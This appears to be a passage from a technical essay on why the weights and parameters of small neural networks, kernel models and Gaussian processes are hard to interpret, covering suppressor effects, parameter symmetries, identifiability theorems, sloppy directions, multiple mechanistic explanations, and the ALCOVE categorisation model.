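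For ordinary least squares, the pattern is also proportional to the covariance between each input and the known answer, which anyone can calculate without a model. The correction therefore helps readers avoid misusing the weights, but it adds nothing to what the covariance already shows. With a penalty on the weights, the pattern is no longer exactly proportional to the covariance. A pattern also can't replace the weights as a description of the network, because it gives x₂ a value of zero even though the prediction x₁ − x₂ fails without x₂.

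Brain researchers still use the correction. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity but reports only the absolute sizes of the results, because class labels, penalties and correlations between sources can affect the signs. For nonlinear models, *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) fits a linear approximation around one example and then applies a similar correction to nearby data.

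### Correlated inputs

Suppressors are an extreme case of a general problem. With two standardised inputs and a standardised answer, the least-squares weight on the first input is

w₁ = (r₁ − r₁₂r₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the inputs' correlations with the answer and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Swapping r₁ and r₂ gives the weight on the second input. The table shows the weights for several sets of correlations. The names of the three kinds of suppression are those in *Role of Suppressor Variables in Primary Prevention Obesity Research*.

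| Case | r₁ | r₂ | r₁₂ | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated inputs | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Overlapping inputs | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Classical suppression | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.94 | −0.56 |
| Negative suppression | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Reciprocal suppression | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The weights equal the correlations only in the first row. In negative suppression, the second input correlates positively with the answer but has a negative weight.

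The weights also become unstable as r₁₂ approaches 1, because the denominator approaches zero. With r₁₂ = 0.95, correlations of 0.60 and 0.58 with the answer give weights of about 0.50 and 0.10. A difference of 0.02 in the correlations, which could easily be chance, produces a fivefold difference in the weights. Dawid and colleagues recommend a penalty to remove such leftover freedom in the weights. The penalty makes the weights steadier, but its form influences how the effect is divided among the inputs. Penalising the squares of the weights tends to spread the effect over similar inputs, while penalising their absolute values tends to concentrate it on one.

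The weights of a model that combines different kinds of data are easy to misread. Price and colleagues trained a model to distinguish young adults with and without a history of childhood maltreatment, and interpreted its weights as evidence of differences in brain structure. The inputs also included socioeconomic status, cognitive functioning and psychiatric symptoms. Winter, Goltermann and colleagues objected in *Interpreting weights of multimodal machine learning models* (2021) that the results were probably due to the known links between such clinical variables and maltreatment, and that the weights gave no information about the unique association between maltreatment and brain structure.

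### Reading a weight as a causal effect

A large weight doesn't mean that changing the input would change the outcome. A symptom may be the best predictor of a disease because the disease causes it, but treating the symptom won't necessarily cure the disease.

In the x₁ − x₂ example, editing the data affects the prediction differently from changing the disturbance in the world. Raising only x₂ by 1 in the data file lowers the prediction by 1. If the disturbance increases by 1, both inputs rise by 1 and the prediction stays the same. The answer y doesn't change in either case.

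The same ambiguity affects checks for discrimination. A hiring model may have a nonzero weight on sex because it uses sex to predict performance, or because it removes an irrelevant difference between men and women from another input. Haufe and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that telling these two cases apart requires knowing how the data arose, which the weights alone don't show.

### Aftershocks: 13,451 parameters or two

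A single neuron can sometimes match a large network. In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict where aftershocks occur. It had twelve inputs describing how the earthquake changed the stress in the ground, six hidden layers of 50 units, and 13,451 parameters in total. Its AUC was 0.849, compared with 0.583 for the standard stress criterion. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen place with aftershocks gets a higher score than a randomly chosen place without them.

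*One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction* (Mignan and Broccardo, 2019) replaced the network with one neuron whose only input was a measure of the stress change. With only a weight and an offset to train, the neuron reached an AUC of 0.85. The AUC depends only on how a model ranks the places, and with one input, any positive weight gives the same ranking. The accuracy therefore came from the choice of stress measure, and training only set how that measure was converted into a probability.

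DeVries and colleagues reported that three simple stress measures each explained more than 98% of the variation in their network's predictions, and presented this as a physical insight from deep learning. Mignan and Broccardo objected that the same group had already obtained similar AUCs with such measures in 2017, before training the network.

A second version of the neuron used distance from the earthquake and the fault's average slip instead of stress, and had an AUC of 0.86. Stress changes generally weaken with distance and grow with slip, so the two versions share much of their information. We can't tell from their accuracy which of these quantities triggers aftershocks, even though each weight is easy to read.

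### Kronecker coefficients: 22 parameters and one threshold

Kronecker coefficients are whole numbers that arise in the mathematics of symmetry. Each is determined by three partitions of a number n, which are ways of writing n as a sum, such as 6 = 3 + 2 + 1. Deciding whether a coefficient is zero is NP-hard, so mathematicians know of no fast method that always works. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Kronecker Coefficients*, Butbaia, Lee and Ruehle (2025) trained small models to predict whether a coefficient is zero.

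One of their networks has a single input, b, which is the sum of a score for each of the three partitions. The score runs from 0 to 100 and comes from a table of the differences between all partitions of n. For n = 6, the partitions 6 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 score 100, and 3 + 2 + 1 scores 0. The network has seven hidden units, each of which computes max(0, α + βb), and it adds up their outputs to get the log-odds that the coefficient is not zero:

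z = γ₀ + Σᵢ γᵢ max(0, αᵢ + βᵢb)

This makes 3 × 7 + 1 = 22 parameters. Butbaia and colleagues print all of them for n = 14, where the network is about 83% accurate. They noticed that units 1, 2 and 3 each have α = 0 and a negative β. Since b is never negative, these units always output 0, and their nine parameters have no effect. Each of the others either stays on for all values of b or switches on at b = −α/β, so we can write out the whole function:

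| Range of b | Units that are on | Log-odds of a nonzero coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8.75 | 6 | 2.82 + 0.225b |
| 8.75 to 8.97 | 5, 6 | 3.53 + 0.143b |
| 8.97 to 24.8 | 4, 5, 6 | 4.80 + 0.003b |
| Above 24.8 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 6.75 − 0.076b |

As b increases, the log-odds rise at first, stay almost flat, and then fall steadily, reaching zero at b ≈ 88.7. The network therefore predicts a nonzero coefficient when b is below 88.7 and a zero coefficient when b is above it.

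Reading the units one by one would be misleading. Unit 6 has positive input and output weights, which suggests that a larger b makes a nonzero coefficient more likely. But units 4 and 5 almost completely cancel this effect, and unit 7 makes the slope negative.

The predicted probability rises from 94% at b = 0 to 99% at b = 9, but this rise is probably an accident of training. For n = 18 and n = 20, every triple of partitions with b below about 44 has a nonzero coefficient. If n = 14 is similar, the true probability is 100% throughout this range. Few triples have such a small b, so they had little influence on the fit.

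For a yes-or-no prediction, only the crossing point matters. Butbaia and colleagues found that logistic regression, with two parameters, puts it at about 85 and is about 84% accurate. When they tested thresholds directly, the best was near 80, with an accuracy of about 85%. The network with 22 parameters is thus slightly less accurate than the best single threshold.

No model can do much better than 85% with b as its only input. A transformer that received the full partitions reached 99% for n = 14, but nobody has yet explained how. The small network is easy to understand because its input leaves out most of what makes the problem hard. Its weights don't explain why b is related to the coefficients.

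### Restricting the weights of larger networks

Designers can keep some weights in a larger network readable by restricting their values or their role. *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors* (Pinto and Paquette, 2025) does this in a network that detects students who "game the system", for example by guessing or by extracting answers from the hints in a mathematics program. The input is a sequence of five actions, each described by yes-or-no features, such as whether the student repeated an earlier answer. The network slides filters along the sequence, each covering three actions at a time.

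One penalty, the sum of |W² − W| over the filter weights, pushes every weight towards 0 or 1. A weight of 1 means the feature must be present, and a weight of 0 means it doesn't matter. Other penalties discourage long lists of required features and impossible combinations. The last layer has no trained weights in the final model. It outputs "gaming" if at least one filter matches completely, so the filters contain everything the network has learned.

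After training repeatedly and removing duplicates, Pinto and Paquette kept 132 filters. On new data, the filters had a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.319. A model with 13 patterns written by a human expert had scored 0.330, an earlier machine-learning model 0.218, and a set of classifiers built on the expert's features 0.376. The filters' kappa on the training data was 0.541, so some of them probably fit accidents of that data.

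The filters recovered none of the expert's patterns. They required 12 features on average, compared with about 5 for the expert's patterns, so a reader would have to check nearly 1,600 conditions to review the whole model. Each weight has an exact meaning, but Pinto and Paquette have not yet tested whether people can use the full set.

*Sparse learned kernels for interpretable and efficient medical time series processing* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents SMoLK, a network that also uses filters. It has a single layer of short filters, the "kernels" of the title, that slide along a medical signal. The output is a weighted sum of the filters' responses, so a doctor can see which shapes in the signal contributed to it. SMoLK matched the performance of networks orders of magnitude larger at finding corrupted stretches in pulse recordings and at detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular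 heartbeat.

### Restricting how inputs combine

SparXnet, which Ledent and Liu (2025), in *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantee*, introduced, limits each path through the network to one input. The prediction is

F(x) = β + Σₖ θₖ fₖ( Σᵤ Wᵏᵤ xᵤ )

For each path k, the selection weights Wᵏᵤ are positive and sum to 1, because they come from a softmax. Lowering the softmax temperature during training pushes one of them towards 1 and the others towards 0. The function fₖ is a neural network and may have thousands of parameters, but it has only one input, so a reader can plot it as a curve and ignore its weights.

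The table compares SparXnet's AUC on six real datasets with that of an ordinary neural network, logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

| Dataset | SparXnet | Ordinary network | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.899 | 0.887 | 0.854 | 0.924 |
| Breast cancer | 0.989 | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Credit risk | 0.910 | 0.893 | 0.851 | 0.949 |
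| Customer churn | 0.832 | 0.754 | 0.837 | 0.838 |
| Heart disease | 0.853 | 0.874 | 0.945 | 0.950 |
| Recidivism | 0.703 | 0.668 | 0.716 | 0.715 |

SparXnet did at least as well as the ordinary network on five of the six datasets, so its restrictions reduced performance little relative to that baseline. But logistic regression, which is easier to read, did better than SparXnet on four of the six, by a wide margin on heart disease. The curves were worth their extra complexity only for adult income and credit risk.

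The selection is sometimes incomplete, so a path mixes several inputs and its curve is harder to interpret. Ledent and Liu note that the signs of the final weights θₖ in the credit model agree with intuition, but turning a curve fₖ upside down and reversing the sign of its weight leaves the prediction unchanged. Only the product θₖfₖ shows whether an input raises or lowers the risk.

Xu, Negri and Roth (2025), in *NIMO*, keep the coefficients of a linear model and let a neural network adjust them:

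f(x) = β₀ + Σⱼ xⱼβⱼ (1 + gⱼ(x₋ⱼ)), with gⱼ(0) = 0

Here x₋ⱼ stands for all the inputs except xⱼ. The inputs are standardised, so 0 is the average. If every other input is at its average, all their terms vanish, the adjustment gⱼ is zero, and the prediction is exactly β₀ + βⱼxⱼ. The coefficient βⱼ is therefore the change in the prediction when input j rises by one standard deviation and every other input is average.

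The effect can be very different elsewhere. In one of their test problems the answer, apart from noise, is

3x₁(1 + tanh(10x₂)) − 3x₂(1 + sin(−2x₁))

The coefficient of x₁ is 3, which is the slope with respect to x₁ when x₂ = 0. At x₁ = 0, the slope is 12 if x₂ = 1 and −6 if x₂ = −1. So an input with a positive coefficient can have a negative effect when the other input is only one standard deviation from its average. If the two inputs are independent and symmetric around zero, the average slope is still 3, so in this case the coefficient summarizes the effect of x₁ fairly well across the whole population but poorly for individuals.

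Xu and colleagues compared NIMO with an ordinary network and with Lasso, a linear model that penalises the absolute sizes of its weights. On the test problem above, the squared error was 0.17 for NIMO, 0.45 for the ordinary network and 18.98 for Lasso. With 50 inputs and a different function, the errors were 0.33, 13.72 and 13.12. Both problems have the same form as NIMO, which gives it an advantage. On real data, NIMO predicted diabetes progression about as well as the other methods did. On Boston house prices, it clearly beat Lasso and roughly matched the ordinary network. NIMO cannot represent a term such as xⱼ², because gⱼ cannot depend on xⱼ, so the analyst has to add such terms by hand.

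A coefficient in NIMO has the same meaning as in a linear model, and the same weaknesses. For example, if x₁ = y + e and x₂ = e, the linear part alone predicts y perfectly, and x₂ again gets a coefficient of −1, apart from rescaling.

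## When different parameter values give the same network

In SparXnet, turning a curve upside down and reversing the sign of its weight leaves every prediction unchanged. Many small networks have redundancies like this. If a parameter can change without affecting the network's output, a reader can't learn anything about the function from that parameter's value alone.

### Reordering, flipping and rescaling units

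Hidden units have no natural order because the output adds up their contributions. Swapping two units along with all their weights gives the same function, so unit 3 in one trained network need not correspond to unit 3 in another. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) describes further redundancies that depend on the function each unit applies to its total input.

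One common choice is tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Since tanh(−t) = −tanh(t),

a tanh(wx + b) = (−a) tanh(−wx − b)

A tanh unit a·tanh(wx + b) gives the same output if w, b and a all change sign. The sign of the product aw, rather than of w or a alone, therefore shows whether the unit raises or lowers the network's output as x increases. A network with n tanh units has n! possible orders and 2ⁿ choices of sign, so a three-unit network has 48 equivalent versions and a ten-unit network has about 3.7 billion.

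A ReLU unit computes max(0, z). Multiplying its incoming weights and offset by any positive number, and dividing its output weight by the same number, doesn't change the network's output. The Kronecker network used ReLU units, each with an offset α, an incoming weight β and an output weight γ. Doubling α and β and halving γ, for example, gives the same function. That function depends only on where the unit switches on (−α/β), in which direction, and how much slope it adds (γβ), so the network's 22 parameters amount to at most 15 adjustable quantities.

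The precision-matrix network has a similar redundancy. It computes P as UᵀU, so reversing all the signs in one row of U leaves P unchanged. It is therefore better to interpret P than U.

A convention can pick one version from each set of equivalent parameter values. Neruda (2005), in *Feed-forward Neural Networks and Minimal Search Space Learning*, restricted training to networks whose hidden units were sorted by their parameters. Training used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of networks, combines them and makes random changes. One test was XOR, the task of outputting 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The restricted algorithm took 1,075 iterations to reach an error of 0.00001, compared with 1,988 for the ordinary version.

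### A shared width and feature weights

Some kernels have both a shared width and a feature weight for each input:

K(x, xᵢ) = exp( −Σⱼ wⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢⱼ)² / (2σ²) )

Only the ratios wⱼ/σ² affect the result. All three rows below describe the same kernel:

| Width σ | Feature weights | w₁/σ² | w₂/σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 and 0.01 | 25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 4 and 0.04 | 25 | 0.25 |
| 0.199 | 0.990 and 0.0099 | 25 | 0.25 |

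The first two kernels compute the same function, although the second has twice the width and four times the weight on the first input. The second kernel therefore doesn't reach farther or give the first input more importance. The designer has to fix a convention before anyone can interpret the width or the weights, for example by requiring the weights to add up to 1, as in the last row.

The convention also affects what a change in a weight means. Suppose retraining raises w₂/σ² from 0.25 to 25 and leaves w₁/σ² at 25. If the weights are scaled to add up to 1, the first weight falls from 0.99 to 0.5, although a difference on the first input contributes as much to the distance as before. These weights are shares, so they are suitable for comparing inputs within one network, but wⱼ/σ² is safer for comparing networks.

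### When the function determines the parameters

In some networks, reordering and sign flips are the only redundancies. Sussmann proved this in 1992 for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, restate the theorem with three conditions:

- Every unit has at least one nonzero incoming weight. Otherwise its output is constant, and the network's offset could replace it.
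- No two units have the same incoming weights and offset, or the same values with all signs reversed. Otherwise one unit could do the work of both, and only the combined output weight would matter.
- Every unit has a nonzero output weight. Otherwise its incoming weights could take any values.

If two networks meet these conditions and compute the same function, they have the same number of units, and their parameters differ only in order and sign. The functions only need to agree on some open region, however small, because the values of such a function there determine it everywhere.

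Kůrková and Neruda proved a similar theorem in 1994 for RBF networks with Gaussian units. It requires that no output weight be zero and that no two units share both a centre and a width. Gaussian units have no sign flip, so reordering them is the only way to change the parameters without changing the network's function. Kůrková and Kainen (2014), in *Comparing fixed and variable-width Gaussian networks*, extended the result to units with a separate width for each input.

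Their short proof for one input starts by assuming that two different networks compute the same function. Subtracting one network from the other and merging identical units then leaves a sum of distinct Gaussian bumps that equals zero everywhere. Far enough to the right, the widest bump (or the rightmost of the widest, if several tie) is so much higher than the others that they cannot cancel it, so its weight must be zero. The same argument applies to each remaining bump in turn, so every weight must be zero, which contradicts the assumption that the networks differ.

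*Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) extends an earlier theorem by Fefferman on tanh networks with several layers. No equally simple theorem holds for ReLU networks. For example, max(0, x) − max(0, −x) and max(0, x + 1) − max(0, −x − 1) − 1 both equal x. The units switch at x = 0 in the first network and at x = −1 in the second, so no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other.

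### Close functions can have distant parameters

The uniqueness theorems assume we know the function exactly over a whole region. Training data give its values only at certain points, often with noise, so many slightly different functions fit the data. Bioli and colleagues warn that networks with nearly equal outputs need not have nearly equal parameters.

Two tanh units with almost the same incoming weight show why:

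f(x) = (1/ε) tanh((1 + ε)x) − (1/ε) tanh(x)

With ε = 0.01 the output weights are 100 and −100, and with ε = 0.001 they are 1,000 and −1,000, yet the two functions differ by less than 0.004 at every input. Each network satisfies Sussmann's conditions, so its parameters are unique in theory, but even slight noise would make it impossible to tell which network produced the data.

Bioli and colleagues also prove that if a sequence of networks approaches the function of a network with the same number of units, none of them redundant, the parameters in the sequence cannot grow without limit. This result doesn't apply to the example above because no two-unit tanh network computes the limiting function.

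Training data may not determine the widths either. Kůrková and Kainen prove that two Gaussian networks with different fixed widths can't compute exactly the same function unless it is zero everywhere. But with enough units, a network of any fixed width can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like. They also show that, for any finite training set, networks of every width can reach the smallest possible training error. The four-example RBF networks with widths of 0.2 and 0.1 both fit the data exactly, and averaging them gives a third exact fit, which predicts 0.35 for the query.

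### Variance and range inside a bounded region

More data don't always solve the problem. Zhang (2004), in *Inconsistent Estimation and Asymptotically Equal Interpolations in Model-Based Geostatistics*, studied Gaussian processes that describe measurements at different places. In the simplest case, the covariance between two places at distance h is

σ_f² exp(−h/ℓ)

where σ_f² is the variance and ℓ is the length-scale, which geostatisticians call the range. Zhang proved that if all the measurements come from one bounded region, no method can reliably recover the variance and the range, however many measurements there are. Their ratio σ_f²/ℓ is recoverable.

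This is partly because, at small distances, the average squared difference between the values at two places depends on σ_f² and ℓ only through their ratio. For places a distance h apart, it equals 2σ_f²(1 − exp(−h/ℓ)), which is approximately 2hσ_f²/ℓ when h is much smaller than ℓ.

| Variance | Range | Ratio | Average squared difference at h = 0.01 | At h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.098 | 1.84 |
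| 2 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.099 | 2.85 |
| 1.8 | 0.4 | 4.5 | 0.089 | 2.57 |

Measuring more densely adds many pairs of nearby places, which can be used to estimate the ratio. The first two models differ mainly at long distances, but a bounded region has room for only a few places far enough apart for their values to be nearly independent.

The proof uses the fact that, inside the region, two models with the same ratio assign probability 1 to the same events. Suppose a method converged with probability 1 to the correct range, 0.2, when the first model was true. It would then also converge to 0.2 with probability 1 when the second model was true, even though the correct range would be 0.4.

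Zhang tested how much this matters in practice by simulating 1,000 datasets for each of several settings in a unit square. The table shows how widely the estimates varied when the true variance was 1 and the true range was 0.3.

| Quantity | True value | Standard deviation with 125 places | With 289 places | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.3 | 0.133 | 0.121 | 9% |
| Variance | 1 | 0.399 | 0.393 | 2% |
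| Ratio | 3.33 | 0.492 | 0.288 | 42% |

Uncertainty about the parameters did little harm to predictions. Zhang used the three models in the first table to predict values at 31 new places from data generated by the first model. The first two models gave almost the same predictions and uncertainty estimates. The third gave similar predictions but clearly different uncertainty estimates, even though its variance and range are at least as close to the true values as the second model's.

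The theorem also suggests the shortcut of fixing the range at any convenient value and estimating only the variance, since the ratio will still converge to its true value. But *Estimation and Prediction using generalized Wendland Covariance Functions under fixed domain asymptotics* (2016) cites simulations by Kaufman and Shaby in which this approach caused problems even with large samples.

### How far Zhang's result extends

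The result applies to one to three inputs with a shared range, and to the Matérn family of kernels, which includes the exponential kernel, provided the kernel's smoothness setting is known. It also requires the region to stay bounded. If the region grows as measurements accumulate, all the parameters can usually be estimated, as Bachoc (2020) explains in *Asymptotic analysis of maximum likelihood estimation of covariance parameters for Gaussian processes*.

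Paananen and colleagues and Cai both apply Zhang's result to ARD, and Cai considers it the mathematical reason not to expect the widths to converge. But an ARD kernel of the usual Gaussian form is a product with one factor per input, which Zhang's theorem does not cover.

*Fixed-domain asymptotic properties of maximum composite likelihood estimators* (2022) reports that data from a bounded region can determine every covariance parameter of a product kernel with an exponential factor for each of two or more inputs. *Fixed-domain asymptotics for a subclass of Matérn-type Gaussian random fields* proves a similar result for certain smoother products. Both results are for unlimited data. Cai reports that with an ordinary sample, two fits can have nearly the same marginal likelihood and predictions but visibly different widths.

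### Stiff and sloppy directions

In Zhang's simulations, as is common, the data determine some combinations of parameters much better than others. With 289 places and a true range of 0.3, the standard deviation of the estimates was about 9% of the true value for the ratio of variance to range, and 40% for the range itself. Increasing the variance while holding the range fixed soon worsens the fit, but increasing both in proportion hardly affects it.

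For any model, we can use the curvature of the loss to find combinations of parameters that can change with little or no effect on the loss. The second derivatives of the loss at the best fit form a matrix, and each eigenvector of this matrix is a combination of parameters. Its eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss rises when the parameters move in that direction. Directions with large eigenvalues are called stiff, and those with small eigenvalues are called sloppy. An exact redundancy has an eigenvalue of zero. For example, in a model with feature weights and a shared width, doubling the width and quadrupling every weight leaves the loss unchanged.

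Gutenkunst and colleagues found in 2007 that sloppiness was widespread in models of biological systems. In a sloppy model, individual parameters can be very uncertain while many predictions remain precise, because the uncertain combinations of parameters have little effect on those predictions. Those combinations may still matter for a new kind of prediction. For example, the first two models in Zhang's comparison predict very different amounts of variation across a much larger region.

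### Several optima and near-equal models

Curvature describes only the parameter values near one solution, and training may find others. Cai explains that the marginal likelihood of a Gaussian process can have several peaks, each with its own pattern of relevant inputs. Training runs that start from different values may therefore select different inputs. If one peak is clearly higher than the rest, a run that ends at a lower peak has failed to find the best solution. If several peaks are almost equally high, the data support more than one interpretation.

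Equally good versions of the four-example network can differ greatly. With a width of 0.01 for the first input, the leave-one-out error is practically zero whether the second input has a width of 0.05 or 10. The second input appears highly relevant with a width of 0.05, where its weight 1/σ² is 400, and irrelevant with a width of 10, where its weight is 0.01. Both versions predict 1 for the query (0.6, 0.85). For the query (0.5, 0.85), which is equally far from B and C on the first input, the version with a width of 0.05 predicts 0 and the other predicts 0.50.

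The set of all models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best is sometimes called a Rashomon set. Reporting a parameter's range across this set is more honest than reporting its value in the best model. Here, the second input's weight would span at least 0.01 to 400, so we cannot tell from the four examples whether the input is relevant. The first two breast tissue classifiers, which differed on measurements 4 and 14, had the same problem on a larger scale.

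### Why a ranking can survive

The ranking of inputs by width stays the same if the uncertain combination changes all the widths by a common factor. Suppose the data determine that σ_f/σ is 1 for one input and 0.25 for another. The widths are then 1 and 4 if σ_f is 1, or 10 and 40 if σ_f is 10. In both cases the first input ranks higher, and its width is a quarter of the other's. A fixed cutoff is less reliable, because a maximum width of 1 keeps the first input when σ_f is 1 but rejects it when σ_f is 10.

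Cai therefore recommends reporting widths on a relative scale and not treating small differences as meaningful. But if the data don't determine how to divide a weight between two similar inputs, the order of the widths is uncertain too.

Identifying the relevant inputs requires less information than estimating their widths. Jiang and Tokdar proved in 2021 that a Gaussian process model with an on/off switch for each input can find the right set of inputs as the data grow. As Cai explains, the model assigns a probability to every set, and the total probability of the wrong sets approaches zero.

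The proof depends on a model with an irrelevant input approaching the true function more slowly, which happens because a function of more inputs takes more data to learn. This slowdown is large enough to rule out the larger model when the true function has limited smoothness, but too small for the proof to work when the function is infinitely smooth.

The theorem allows the number of candidate inputs to grow with the sample size n. With d₀ relevant inputs and smoothness β, the logarithm of that number can grow roughly as n^(d₀/(2β + d₀)). The theorem therefore allows more candidates when the function is rougher. With two relevant inputs, for example, the exponent is 1/3 for a smoothness of 2 and 1/2 for a smoothness of 1.

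This result is compatible with Zhang's. Multiplying all the feature weights by a common factor leaves a zero weight at zero, so we can know that an input is irrelevant without knowing the other inputs' widths. The two theorems also assume different data. Zhang assumes measurements that fill one bounded region ever more densely, while Jiang and Tokdar assume independent random inputs from a Gaussian distribution, which is unbounded.

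### Many explanations of one known network

Even when we know every parameter exactly, we may be unable to settle on one explanation of what the network does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to list the possible explanations. Their main example computes XOR with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They looked for explanations in terms of logic gates, such as AND and OR, in two ways:

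- In the circuit-first search, they deleted every possible combination of units and connections and kept each remaining part, or circuit, that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that matched the activity of its units.
- In the algorithm-first search, they started with a formula for XOR and looked for units that could represent its intermediate steps. To test a match, they ran the network on one input, copied the activity of the chosen units into a run on another input, and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted.

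The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The algorithm-first search tested only two formulas but found 159 perfect matches, with some for each.

An appendix gives the details of a similar network and lists 24 interpretations of one of its circuits. One unit in the second hidden layer shows how they arise. It has different levels of activity for different inputs, and an analyst must choose where to divide them into 0 and 1:

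| Network inputs | Activity of the unit | Value with a cut at 0.777 | Value with a cut at 0.987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | Below 0.777 | 0 | 0 |
| Both 0 | Between 0.777 and 0.987 | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly one is 1 | Above 0.987 | 1 | 1 |

With the higher cut, the unit computes XOR, and the output can copy it. With the lower cut, the unit computes only "not both", so the output instead reverses the result of a neighbouring unit that computes the opposite of XOR.

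Some of the 24 interpretations assign the same values to every unit and differ only in which gate produced them. For example, "not A" and "B and not A" give different results only when A and B are both 0, which never happens for these two units. Grouping interpretations that assign the same values leaves six groups. The published totals therefore probably overstate the number of substantially different explanations, but even this one circuit has several.

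Increasing the size of the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

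Méloux and colleagues consider several replies. One is that an explanation only needs to be useful, for instance in predicting or controlling what the network does, so it doesn't matter if others work equally well. This is reasonable for those purposes, but anyone who accepts it can no longer claim to have found *the* algorithm in the network. Another is to prefer the simplest explanation. In their experiments, simplicity did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

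A third reply is to make the tests stricter, so that they require explanations to account for all of the network's internal states and justify any omissions. This seems the most promising reply, since many of the competing circuits omit parts that are active in the full network. The researchers acknowledge that large language models may behave differently from tiny networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

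If a parameter is designed to have a specific meaning, as a kernel width is, nobody has to choose between competing accounts of its role, but the data may still not determine its value.

### Checks a reader can run

Before comparing two fits, a reader should remove the exact redundancies, for example by sorting the units, fixing their signs and making the feature weights add up to 1. Otherwise two identical networks may look different. Four checks then show how much the remaining parameter values can vary.

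One check is to train the same model on the same data from several starting points. If the losses differ, some runs have stopped at a poor solution. If the losses match but the parameters differ, the data don't determine those parameters. Cai suggests starting each width near the median distance between examples on that input, and treating the relevances with caution if the marginal likelihood varies widely between runs. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement, since the runs may all have started near the same solution.

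Resampling shows how much the parameters and their ranking change when the model is refitted to many random samples of the data. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws examples with replacement, so about 63% of the draws have at least one duplicate in the sample. This ruins leave-one-out training, because when the network leaves out one copy, another remains at distance zero with the correct answer, which favors a kernel that is far too narrow. Subsamples drawn without replacement avoid this, although their smaller size tends to make the best kernel somewhat wider.

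**Profiling** means fixing one parameter at a series of values, refitting all the others each time, and plotting the best loss. A flat curve means the other parameters can compensate for changes in this one. Refitting is essential, as Zhang's plots show. When the variance rose in proportion to the range, the likelihood stayed almost flat beyond its peak. With the variance held at 1, the likelihood had a sharp peak near the true range, which would suggest that the data determine the range well. Maximising the profile also worked every time, whereas a standard method that adjusted both parameters together converged slowly and sometimes failed.

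To test whether fitting can recover known parameter values, one can choose plausible values, simulate data from the model with the same inputs and amount of noise as the real data, and fit the model to the simulated data. In Zhang's simulations with 289 places and a true range of 0.3, the middle 90% of the estimates ran from 0.16 to 0.54. A fitted range of 0.3 on a similar dataset is therefore not clearly different from 0.2 or 0.4. This is a best case because the simulated data come from the model itself, and estimates can be worse when real data don't follow the model. A parameter that can't be recovered in the simulation is not safe to interpret in the real fit.

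## Small networks fitted to human and animal behaviour

Psychologists use small networks to model how people and animals learn. Researchers fit a network to predict a learner's choices, including the mistakes, and then interpret the fitted network as a description of the learner. In some models, every parameter stands for a psychological quantity from the start. In others, researchers fit a general-purpose network and work out afterwards what it does.

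### ALCOVE and the exemplar model

Robert Nosofsky's exemplar model of 1986 assumes that people classify a new item by comparing it with remembered examples. The probability of choosing category A is the item's total similarity to the A examples, divided by its total similarity to all the examples. This is the kernel-averaging formula with A examples labelled 1 and B examples labelled 0.

The exemplar model doesn't explain how people learn what to compare. Kruschke, in *ALCOVE*, turned it into a network that learns from one trial to the next. The network has one input for each psychological dimension, such as size or colour, and one hidden unit for each training example. Hidden unit j responds to an item x with

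hⱼ = exp( −c Σᵢ αᵢ |xᵢ − eⱼᵢ| )

where eⱼᵢ is the value of example j on dimension i. The specificity c stands for how sharply people tell items apart, and the attention strength αᵢ stands for how much attention they give to dimension i. Similarity falls to 37% at a distance of 1/(cαᵢ) along dimension i, so this distance plays the part of the kernel width. Kruschke notes that a Gaussian kernel is sometimes more suitable, and that it would make ALCOVE a type of RBF network.

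The output for category k is a weighted sum of the responses, and a softmax turns the outputs into choice probabilities:

oₖ = Σⱼ wₖⱼ hⱼ, with P(k) = exp(φoₖ) / Σₘ exp(φoₘ)

The association weights wₖⱼ link examples to categories and may be negative. The constant φ sets how consistently the learner picks the category with the highest output.

After each choice, the learner finds out the correct category, and the network adjusts its weights by gradient descent. If δₖ is the target for category k minus its output, the changes are

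Δwₖⱼ = λ_w δₖ hⱼ

Δαᵢ = −λ_α c Σⱼ (Σₖ δₖwₖⱼ) hⱼ |xᵢ − eⱼᵢ|

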